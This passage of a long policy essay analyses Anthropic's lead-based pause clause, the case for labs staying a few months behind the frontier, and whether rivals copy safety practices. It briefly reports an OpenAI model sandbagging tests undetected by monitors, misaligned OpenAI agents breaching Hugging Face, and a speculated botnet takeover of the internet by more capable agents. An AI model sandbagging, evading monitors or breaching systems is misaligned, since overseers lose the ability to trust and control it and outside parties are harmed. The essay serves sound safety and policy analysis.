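The delay also uses up the lead that triggers it. If Anthropic were four months ahead and considered anything under two months insignificant, a full stop would last two months at most, assuming rivals kept up their usual pace. Anthropic could also end the delay by making its models safe enough, but it would need to come close to meeting its own recommendations for the industry, including protection against thieves backed by the strongest states. Karnofsky thought meeting a similar standard might take years. Anthropic would probably lose a lead of a few months long before it finished this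 work, and would then be free to end the delay with the work unfinished.

A short delay could still help. Two months might be enough to fix known weaknesses or improve monitoring, and a government that saw the leader stop might take the danger more seriously. But the clause guarantees much less than a promise to wait until the model is safe.

### The delays of November 2026

Anthropic has slowed down without this clause. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay of at least six weeks was mainly to give Anthropic time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it.

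Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Anthropic also began experimenting with a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei had suggested 60 to 90 days as a starting point for a general rule. The shorter period may reflect how long Anthropic thinks it can wait if other labs don't.

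Amodei justified the pretraining delay by citing the need for a higher standard of alignment and security. He did not say that Anthropic was far ahead, and he called six weeks "very substantial" because the race was so close. The policy allows such a delay. In April, Anthropic had clarified that it was free to pause in circumstances the policy did not cover, and the current version adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" doing so.

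Being ahead in public may still have made the delay easier, since a company with the best model on the market has less to lose by waiting six weeks. Anthropic had other reasons to delay. It was facing growing criticism from AI safety researchers and had just sold shares to the public for the first time. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares rose after the announcement, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to hurt the company much. OpenAI's two-week pause in August had not depended on a clear lead either.

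### Honesty or a broken promise

Some critics thought Anthropic had broken its word in February. One recalled many conversations in which employees had described the old policy as binding, and another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of such promises and had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally. He also pointed out that METR's original description of these policies allowed an exception if other developers rushed ahead.

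The critics' broader objection, which also applies to the lead clause, was that a promise does not bind a company very tightly if the company can rewrite it when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust, as long as the company publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. Publishing each change does make weakening the policy embarrassing, and Karnofsky's hopes for the new policy rest largely on that kind of pressure.

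Another critic questioned the collective action argument itself. Anthropic assumes that some developers are careful, others are not, and the careful ones should stay in the race. But a developer is careful only because of what it does, so if it drops precautions to keep up with a careless rival, it loses some of what made it worth keeping in the race.

GovAI researchers Williams and Freund concluded that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its limits than to keep commitments it would not follow. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They liked the new risk reports and public goals, but noted that both still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself.

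Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's larger strategy of trying to lead other companies in a "Race to the Top" on safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, conceded that this strategy works better for the leading company, but that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a poor trade if even Anthropic's precautions are inadequate. The lead clause does little to answer this objection, because Anthropic accelerates the field while gaining its lead, and the promised caution comes only afterwards.

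### Asking every lab to slow down

In a June 2026 article about AI systems that improve themselves, Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". No single lab could provide that option, and Anthropic planned to spend the following months discussing with governments, researchers and rival companies whether a coordinated slowdown could work, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Some people quoted there doubted there was much cause for alarm.

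*Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a post on a personal blog, calls the proposal "pretty convenient" for a company that would keep earning billions in revenue during a pause. A pause that froze the current ranking would benefit the leader. But the leader also gives up the most by stopping, so Karnofsky thought its offer to pause would be the most credible.

Amodei's September essay set out three steps. In the first, Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This agreement would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The essay links to Pacing the Frontier, a petition associated with employees of frontier labs. Employees who thought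 their own company's lead was enough would only need to persuade their managers.

Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment. That is several times longer than the lead he thought American companies usually had over one another. By his estimates, the leader could not gain that much time by slowing down alone.

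It is less clear what a collective slowdown would involve. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "infeasible and undesirable". He still wanted laws to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and according to Johnson he favoured blocking the training and release of new models until suitable safeguards were ready. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, supports some preparation by policymakers but calls "pacing" a vague term that could cover many measures. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

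## The case for staying a few months behind

A lab that wants AI to progress more slowly does not have to wait for its rivals to agree. It can give up the lead on its own. A fast follower still trains and sells large models, but deliberately stays a few months behind the leader. The argument for doing so has four parts:

- A careful lab that leads speeds up its rivals, including careless ones.
- Most safety research works as well on models slightly behind the best.
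- A follower can learn from the leader's mistakes before it is able to repeat them.
- A follower's own releases add little risk, because people can already use similar models.

If all four claims are true, a careful lab can stay a few months behind, keep most of the benefits it wants from being at the frontier, and do less damage than it would by leading.

A lab can stay behind only in its public releases, by keeping its best model in-house until a rival releases something similar, or it can avoid building the leading model at all. While the model is in-house, rivals can't distil it, but the lab can still use it to speed up its own research.

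### What a leader does to its rivals

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted in November 2026 that being ahead accelerates the whole field. After about two years at Anthropic, eventually leading an internal research infrastructure team, Zarkesh reached a similar view in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). According to a summary by the Chinese news site DoNews (2026), Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's progress may help Chinese labs through distillation. Zarkesh also thinks it may push OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

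But rivals may race just as hard if a different lab leads. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it must have started building the model long before. If Anthropic had been three months behind, other labs would have chased OpenAI instead, and the frontier would have been lower by only the gap between the two labs' best models. Short leads therefore limit both the harm and the good that a leader does.

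An example shows what a careful lab gives up and gains by following. Suppose the lab would reach a dangerous ability in January if it led, and a careless rival would learn from it and reach the same ability in April. Without a leader to learn from, the rival would take until May.

| Who reaches the ability | If the careful lab leads | If the careful lab follows |
|---|---|---|
| Careful lab | January | August |
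| Careless lab | April | May |

By following, the careful lab delays the ability's first appearance by four months but delays the careless lab by only one. The careless lab, instead of the careful one, then spends three months as the only lab with the ability. If the careless lab would finish in April whether or not the careful lab leads, following does not delay it at all. Following is then worthwhile only if three more months without the ability are worth more than having the careful lab make the first decisions about it.

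A lab that competes near the front for years also attracts investment to the industry and gives its rivals a reason to spend more. That could have a much larger effect than any one release. But a strong competitor three months behind has most of the same effect, so staying a few months behind does little to reduce it.

### Safety research on slightly older models

In his September essay, Amodei argued that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because that year's models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He wrote that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

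Amodei was arguing that the whole industry should slow down, not that Anthropic should fall behind. But if there is that much to learn from existing models, safety researchers need time more than they need newer models, and a lab three months behind would still have plenty to study.

Some failures do appear first in the newest models. OpenAI's Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors detecting it. Researchers who had only the older model could not have studied this properly. A follower could study it once its own models caught up, but its findings might come too late for the leader, which needs a solution as soon as it has the problem. That delay matters most when the leader is careless and few of its own staff are working on the problem. Outside testers with access to the leader's model can make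 up for some of the delay.

A lag of a few months also leaves a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), critics cite a METR report as evidence that AI's contribution to research has nearly doubled the pace of AI development. At that pace, a lab three months behind is missing what used to be nearly six months of progress, and it would have to cut its lag by about half to keep the gap in ability the same.

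### Learning from other labs' failures

METR published an investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face breach on 26 August 2026. Amodei thought every frontier company should act as if the incident had been its own. A follower three months behind could have read the investigation and copied OpenAI's new security measures before its own agents were capable of a similar attack.

A lab can learn from a rival's accident without being behind, though. Anthropic was roughly level with OpenAI and had already had milder incidents itself. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says it avoided a worse one partly through luck. Being behind adds protection only against failures that the follower's models aren't capable enough to cause. The follower also depends on the leader to notice its own failures and describe them honestly, which a leader worried about lawsuits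 or customers may not do.

The more serious difficulty is that the first failure of a given kind may be catastrophic. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. A follower would suffer from such a catastrophe like everyone else, and it could use the lessons only to prevent the next one, if humanity survived.

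How much a lab can learn by staying a few months behind depends on whether failures get worse gradually. The Hugging Face breach did little economic damage and hurt nobody, yet it led OpenAI to rebuild much of its security. The delay is useful if more warnings like this come before anything irreversible, but not if AI systems behave well until they are capable enough to succeed at something terrible.

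### Releasing second

A lab that follows the frontier adds little risk by releasing a model if people can already use an equally capable one whose safeguards are no better. Developing a model second is not enough to keep the added risk low. GPT-5.5 came after Mythos Preview, but its release still added nearly as much risk as a first release would have.

A follower keeps its marginal risk low only if it waits for the leader's general release and then has safeguards at least as good. By then it would at least know how people had tried to misuse the leader's model. But if the leader restricted its model for six months, the follower would have to withhold its own for as long and would lose revenue because of the leader's decision. A follower that refused to wait could do more harm than a careful leader.

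### Paying to stay close

Some customers will pay only for the best model, and many researchers want to work on it. A follower could lose both, and with them the means to buy more chips, so a three-month lag could grow to a year. At a 2026 summit in Copenhagen, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that companies see the race as a matter of survival even when well-meaning people lead them. If they don't do what the others do, he said, "they're going to disappear" (CEOInterviews, *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*).

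Labs have so far survived trailing the frontier. Google was about six weeks behind the best public models in October 2026, and Chinese labs have attracted American customers while further behind. But Google can fund its AI from its other businesses, and open-weight developers compete largely on price. A company that depends on selling expensive access to its models has neither advantage.

Anthropic's history is more encouraging. It held back the first Claude in 2022, and OpenAI won most of the early public attention with ChatGPT. Four years later, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in a public offering that valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). One long delay evidently did not ruin the company. But it had the best public model by the time of the offering, so its success is not evidence that investors would pay as much for a company that planned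 never to lead.

A follower saves some money because it knows which abilities are possible and can skip some failed experiments. But it still has to buy almost as many chips as the leader to stay only three months behind.

### If every careful lab followed

A single lab can stay a few months behind with little downside if another careful lab leads instead. If every careful lab stays behind, a careless lab will always reach each threshold first. That lab will then decide whether to reveal a new ability and whether to give defenders a head start.

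This objection is strong in theory, but how much it matters depends on how much careful leaders achieve. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, defenders got 16 days before GPT-5.5 became public, or nine weeks if GPT-5.5 does not count. A careless leader might have given them no time. Losing a head start of a few weeks is a real harm, but a small one compared with having a careless lab be the first to develop an ability that could cause a catastrophe during internal use, before any release.

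A lab might try to follow for now and take the lead only when the danger becomes extreme. Building a better model takes months, so the lab would have to recognise that moment early, and its rivals would probably respond by speeding up. It could instead offer to keep following if the labs ahead met certain standards, but a careless leader would have little reason to accept.

The objection also assumes that labs can tell which of them are careful. Zarkesh describes how hard this is from the inside. People who believe their company is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can then justify compromises on safety as necessary to keep the lead. Zarkesh was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" at Anthropic for any decision that risked falling behind. If the staff of several labs reason this way, no lab will volunteer to stay behind, and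 the staff of each will think they are protecting the world from the others.

### How Anthropic's position changed

Anthropic once came close to staying behind the frontier in its public releases, when it waited to deploy the first Claude until the best public models had nearly caught up. *Core views*, from March 2023, explains that Anthropic did not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress and so generally did not publish its capabilities research. The essay describes the company's aims and past behavior, but does not promise that Anthropic will never release the best model.

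Anthropic's emphasis was different when it spoke to investors. The Future of Life Institute points to a pitch, leaked in 2023, in which the company offered a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching" and predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

An investor and others remembered Anthropic's leaders saying in private conversations that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a release. These recollections are the only evidence for a firmer assurance, and it is unclear whether the leaders were making a commitment or describing their plans at the time.

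The difference became important in March 2024, when Anthropic released the Claude 3 models and reported that the largest, Opus, beat GPT-4 on most common benchmarks. Some people in AI safety thought the company had broken its word. Others thought the release had barely moved the frontier, because GPT-4 was a year old and OpenAI had since improved it.

One defence of Anthropic was that the assurance and the pitch to investors could both be true, because a company can be far ahead with its internal models without releasing the best one. Two such companies might even divide the market, each holding back improvements to release if a newcomer became a threat, so that nobody else would find it worthwhile to compete. A sceptic replied that it would be surprising for a company to ask investors for billions while promising never to sell anything much better than its main rival's product. The public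 documents show that Anthropic was reluctant to push the frontier forward in 2022 and 2023, but not that it broke a formal promise in 2024.

Zarkesh describes a longer change in three stages. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing progress forward as desirable. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, after the release of Claude 3, so the account of the earliest stage must be second-hand. The account of the second stage fits the public record reasonably well.

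Anthropic has recently been more open about favouring being at the front. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies' conduct on safety, published nine criticisms, one of which was that Anthropic had commented "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House's accords on superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces Amodei's reply and summarises him as agreeing that this and two other matters "could have been handled better".

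Amodei stood by the idea behind the comment, writing in the same reply that a race to the top works far better when the company behind it is at the frontier, and that experience had taught him this more than once. Several companies can be at the frontier together, so this statement, unlike the comment, leaves room for second place. Anthropic is no longer trying to avoid the lead, but since September it has asked the whole industry to slow down.

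### Bowman's middle position

The position in *The Checklist* (2024) falls between following the frontier and leading it. Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic when he wrote the essay, presented it as his personal opinion and warned that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few of its major points.

Bowman's essay divides the future into three stages. In the first, labs prepare for AI that can replace people in any job done remotely. In the second, they have such systems and use them to do much of the remaining safety research. In the third, the best models are broadly superhuman. Bowman wrote that staying close to the frontier was "perhaps our top priority" in the first stage, subject to safety constraints that might be very demanding.

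His reason was that Anthropic's safety work depends on frontier technology. The company could lose most of its chance to contribute if it failed to find enough computing power, ruined a major training run or missed an important change in how labs build models. These risks of falling far behind don't give a lab a reason to be first, but they do give a follower a reason to leave some margin, because a lab that aims to be three months behind and then ruins a training run may end up six months behind or more.

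Bowman also wanted Anthropic to protect its discoveries if its research put it well ahead of public knowledge, so that it could stay in or near the lead. He expected this to be harder than protecting model weights, because a departing employee can remember an idea that takes only a few sentences to explain.

A lab with Bowman's priorities would therefore act like a fast follower while another lab is ahead, but the two would differ when they had the chance to overtake it. The fast follower would decline, whereas Bowman's priorities give Anthropic no reason to do so if the new model meets its safety standards. His essay does not count the effect on rivals as a disadvantage of leading.

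Following would be a greater disadvantage in the second stage. If AI systems do most safety research, a lab with weaker systems will get less research done, and being three months behind could make a large difference. But the first lab to enter this stage takes the greatest risk, since it has to trust systems that nobody has tested at that level.

Bowman also suggested a way to depend less on which lab leads. His LeCun Test is to imagine that another developer adopts Anthropic's safety policy and puts someone in charge who thinks the dangers are mostly nonsense. A good policy would still keep that developer safe, or at least make any failure obvious to outsiders. If every lab were bound by such a policy, it would matter much less whether the careful labs were in front.

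### The critics of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Bengio told the United Nations Security Council that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions. "Instead, they say they are locked in a race", he added (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Two weeks later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he addressed the companies' researchers and rejected each American company's belief that it must develop the technology before the others because no one else would use it morally.

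Bengio's main argument goes further than this objection to the case for leading. He thinks no company or country is prepared to build AI safely, and that safety work inside the labs is not slowing the race enough. A lab three months behind would be no better prepared, so by this argument its staff should leave too.

Bengio acknowledged that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, and said he was not judging those who stay. An obvious objection to cautious people leaving is that the labs will carry on with less cautious ones. Bengio offers his non-profit, LawZero, as an alternative for those who leave. It is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. Sceptics doubt that its designs will be ready, or capable enough, before the frontier labs' models make them irrelevant. Like a lab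 that follows the frontier, LawZero has to keep up, and it has much less money.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, focused more narrowly on Anthropic. On 18 November, the day before the company's public offering, the center published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories object that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it.

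Over a thousand people had signed within a week. They include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Connor Leahy, who held back his copy of GPT-2 in 2019; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People with such different aims cannot all want Anthropic to slow down. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, described their shared concern as a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The centre's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), also stresses the contrast between Anthropic's image and its conduct.

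Some signatories want more than that. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wrote that Anthropic should immediately stop its drive for self-improving AI and push for a binding law requiring its competitors to stop too. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (2026) considers the defence that AI companies cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than others. He is not sure whether that makes it moral to build the technology, but he is sure that anyone who takes on this responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

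The table separates the objections that a lab could meet by moving back a few places from those that it could not.

| Objection | Made by | What it concerns | Would following answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lab should believe that it has to be first | Bengio | Position | Yes |
| Anthropic races to build self-improving AI first | *The MisAnthropic Statement* | Position | Partly, since it would still be building it |
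| Belief in its own goodness keeps a lab from risking its rank | Zarkesh | Position | Yes, if the lab really accepts second place |
| Competition makes every lab spend too little on safety | Benton | Taking part | No, since a follower also fears falling further behind |
| No lab is prepared to build AI safely | Bengio | Taking part | No |
| A lab in the race must work to end it | Soares | Taking part | No |
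| Anthropic weakened its pledges and lobbied for itself | *The MisAnthropic Statement* | Conduct | No |

Amodei had answered some of these charges before the statement appeared. In his October reply to Calvin, he listed safety measures that had lost Anthropic money or political support, including backing a Californian AI safety law, very aggressively blocking requests related to biological weapons, delaying Mythos, supporting export controls on chips and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these measures hurt Anthropic, though he thinks other considerations forced it to take several of them. The list is good evidence that Anthropic has made sacrifices, but a lab in second place could have made all of them except delaying Mythos, which depended on being first.

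In late November Amodei responded to a different accusation, that Anthropic wants to hand human free will over to AI. According to 凤凰网科技 (Ifeng Technology, 2026), he argued that competitors talk about keeping humans in control but sell products that automate just as much as Anthropic's. He also repeated that Claude should not build the next frontier model on its own without real human oversight and understanding. If the companies' products are as similar as he says, it is unfair to single out Anthropic for selling automation. But that similarity would also mean the world gains less from having one of these companies lead instead of another.

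In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) believes that Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and that it then plans to pause and spend its lead on alignment research. In the plan's favour, CA23 writes that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead when the time comes to pause. Claude Fable 5.2 seemed to give the company a longer public lead in November, but the plan depends on Anthropic's internal lead at a later date, which nobody outside the labs can measure.

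## Whether other labs copy a leader's safety choices

When rivals are only months behind, a leader's safety choice has a lasting effect only if it changes what those rivals do. Premise 2 therefore depends largely on whether the leader influences other labs. A choice can spread to them in four ways: they may imitate it, their customers or the public may demand it, legislators may write it into law, or the leader may disclose something that alarms a government into acting.

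Similar behaviour is weak evidence that one lab influenced another, because labs facing the same danger at the same time may independently take the same precaution. The order of events and the reasons labs give are better evidence.

### How safety frameworks spread

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had such policies by December 2025. The eleven that followed Anthropic include its main American rivals, as well as the South Korean internet company Naver and the Emirati technology company G42. Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

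The less demanding parts of these policies have spread most widely. All twelve policies describe protections for released models, but only nine define capability thresholds and only eight set conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework covers discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are real but not catastrophic problems. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. At least eight of the twenty had not published one by the end of 2025.

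According to Williams and Freund, lawmakers then used company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice asks developers to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, so that they always have the next threshold ready.

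Laws can influence companies that don't want to imitate Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. One of them was xAI, which received an overall safety grade of F.

But a law that makes a company follow its own framework lets the company decide much of what that framework says, so a lab that weakens its framework may also weaken what the law requires of it. Anthropic avoids some of this problem by keeping a separate document for its legal obligations. Legislation is also slow. California took about two years to turn the idea into law, far longer than any top lab has recently stayed ahead of the others, so a lab that wants to shape the law needs to stay influential for years.

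### Who else restricted hacking tools

A week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to the most thoroughly verified users of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Willison (2026) called the model OpenAI's answer to Mythos, but noted that the programme had begun in February, two months before Anthropic's announcement. Users could join the programme by showing government identification.

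OpenAI's approach was also much broader than Anthropic's. It planned to admit thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026), while Anthropic had chosen about 50 organisations. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes how OpenAI later previewed GPT-5.5 Cyber to a select group, but OpenAI had already released the ordinary GPT-5.5 to everyone. It restricted the versions with fewer safeguards but did not copy Anthropic's decision to withhold the main model. Google did something similar with Gemini 4 Argon in September.

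The Chinese company Z.ai changed its behaviour more. It published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June without a safety framework. In August it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, tested and strengthened its controls, and gave selected security partners access first. Z.ai said it did this because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company had deliberately trained the model on hacking tasks, and the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known vulnerabilities.

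Z.ai's delay resembles Project Glasswing, but it was temporary. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts it with the standing registration rules at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone could download GLM-5.3 after two weeks, long before the usual 90 days for fixing vulnerabilities had passed.

### The test of GLM-5.2

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 in June is the clearest case of a lab not copying the leaders' safety choices. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave the model tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that can serve both medicine and weapons. The model refused none of them, The Next Web reported. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

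The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), agreed with AISI that GLM-5.2 was about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, had not matched Claude's safeguards in that time, which is common among open-weight developers. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, safeguards did little to impede AISI's tests of recent open-weight models, though DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused.

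Part of the reason is technical, because most of the safeguards Anthropic added to Fable 5 depend on control of the servers and so don't work for open weights. Z.ai could still have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse the most dangerous requests, which would at least have hindered attackers without the skill to undo that training.

### Why Moonshot removed hacking data

Removing dangerous material from training is one of the few precautions that still work after a developer publishes the weights. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Earlier training had made the model steadily better at hacking, although nobody had set out to teach it this. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept ordinary coding tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

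Moonshot measured the effect by asking models to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro cancelled about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. It also moved the model from above DeepSeek's to below it, according to the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot gave up some performance, but an attacker who wants the stronger of the two open models can download DeepSeek's.

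Moonshot said it curbed its new model's hacking ability because it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). It wanted dangerous abilities to spread gradually, and said K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also thought open models could help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review.

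By this reasoning, the leading labs influence Moonshot mainly through the dates of their public releases. If every closed lab withheld a new hacking ability from the public for a year, a developer that always stayed three months behind public models would wait at least fifteen months to release it. If one closed lab released the ability in April, the developer could release it in July. The three months start when the most permissive closed lab releases the ability, so in spring 2026 they would have started with the release of GPT-5.5, not with Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview.

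Moonshot may also have had political reasons. The week before its announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that find vulnerabilities. The proposal probably came too late to cause the change in training, unless Moonshot knew about it in advance. The White House was also putting pressure on the company, which it had accused in July of using banned American chips.

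### Customers, grades and public pressure

Customers who buy AI for security work have mostly pushed for fewer restrictions. OpenAI made GPT-5.4-Cyber more permissive after some partners complained that earlier models had refused legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach by OpenAI's agents because the guardrails on American frontier models hindered the investigation.

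For such customers, a cautious model can be a worse product. The people its caution protects, such as patients at a hospital that criminals might attack, usually have no say in which model customers buy. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks the benefits to defenders are overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

Public criticism could still give labs a reason to match the most careful one. The Future of Life Institute publishes safety grades partly to encourage this. For its summer 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence collected up to 3 June.

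| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | F |

Of the other companies' grades, only Meta's rose towards Anthropic's, and four fell. This suggests that most of these companies were not catching up with Anthropic's practices. The institute had added two measures, on military use and on safety incidents, which may explain some of the decline.

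Nearly three years after Anthropic published its first safety framework, the institute urged Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a full one. All four release open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once released. Anthropic's example has therefore had the least effect on the developers whose releases can most permanently undo the benefits of a leader's caution.

### What the US government did about Mythos

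US officials were the quickest to react to Mythos Preview. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met bank chiefs to warn them about it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to the president, then suggested licensing AI models much as the government approves medicines.

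On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order also calls for classified tests of models' hacking ability and a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

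CSIS, a Washington think tank, traces the order to Mythos but doubts it will change much in practice. Five large developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already agreed to let the government test their models before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the detailed rules, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House planned to show the finished rules only to companies that might participate. The rules reportedly did not cover open-weight models.

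The government also forced labs to restrict their models, starting with Anthropic. The June directive that led the company to suspend Fable 5 required a licence before any foreigner, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use the Fable or Mythos models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in July that the government had also at first told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected trusted partners. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, therefore briefly had to restrict a model much as Anthropic had chosen to do in April.

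This is the best evidence that events at one lab changed a rival's release. But the Amazon researchers' bypass, not Anthropic's earlier restraint, was the immediate cause of the June directive. A lab that sees a competitor lose access to its customers for 18 days may also become less willing to tell the government about a dangerous ability.

### Does influence require being first?

Several of the practices that spread came from labs that were not ahead at the time.

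| Practice | Where it began | Was that lab ahead? | Who followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | OpenAI, 2019 | Yes | A few groups, for less than a year |
| Safety frameworks | Anthropic, 2023, using METR's idea | No | Eleven companies and several lawmakers |
| Publishing the weights of reasoning models | DeepSeek, 2025 | No | Several Chinese labs |
| Verified access to hacking tools | OpenAI, February 2026 | Level with Anthropic | Anthropic has similar rules |
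| Early access for defenders only | Anthropic, April 2026 | Yes, in hacking | Google, and Z.ai for two weeks |

Anthropic published its framework six months before Claude 3 overtook GPT-4, so the most widely copied safety practice in the industry came from a lab whose public models trailed the leader's. But Anthropic had METR's help and was close enough to the frontier for rivals and legislators to take it seriously. A company with no powerful models would probably have had fewer imitators.

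Competitors copy what seems to work commercially, whether or not it improves safety. For example, the labs that followed DeepSeek's lead made their models harder to control.

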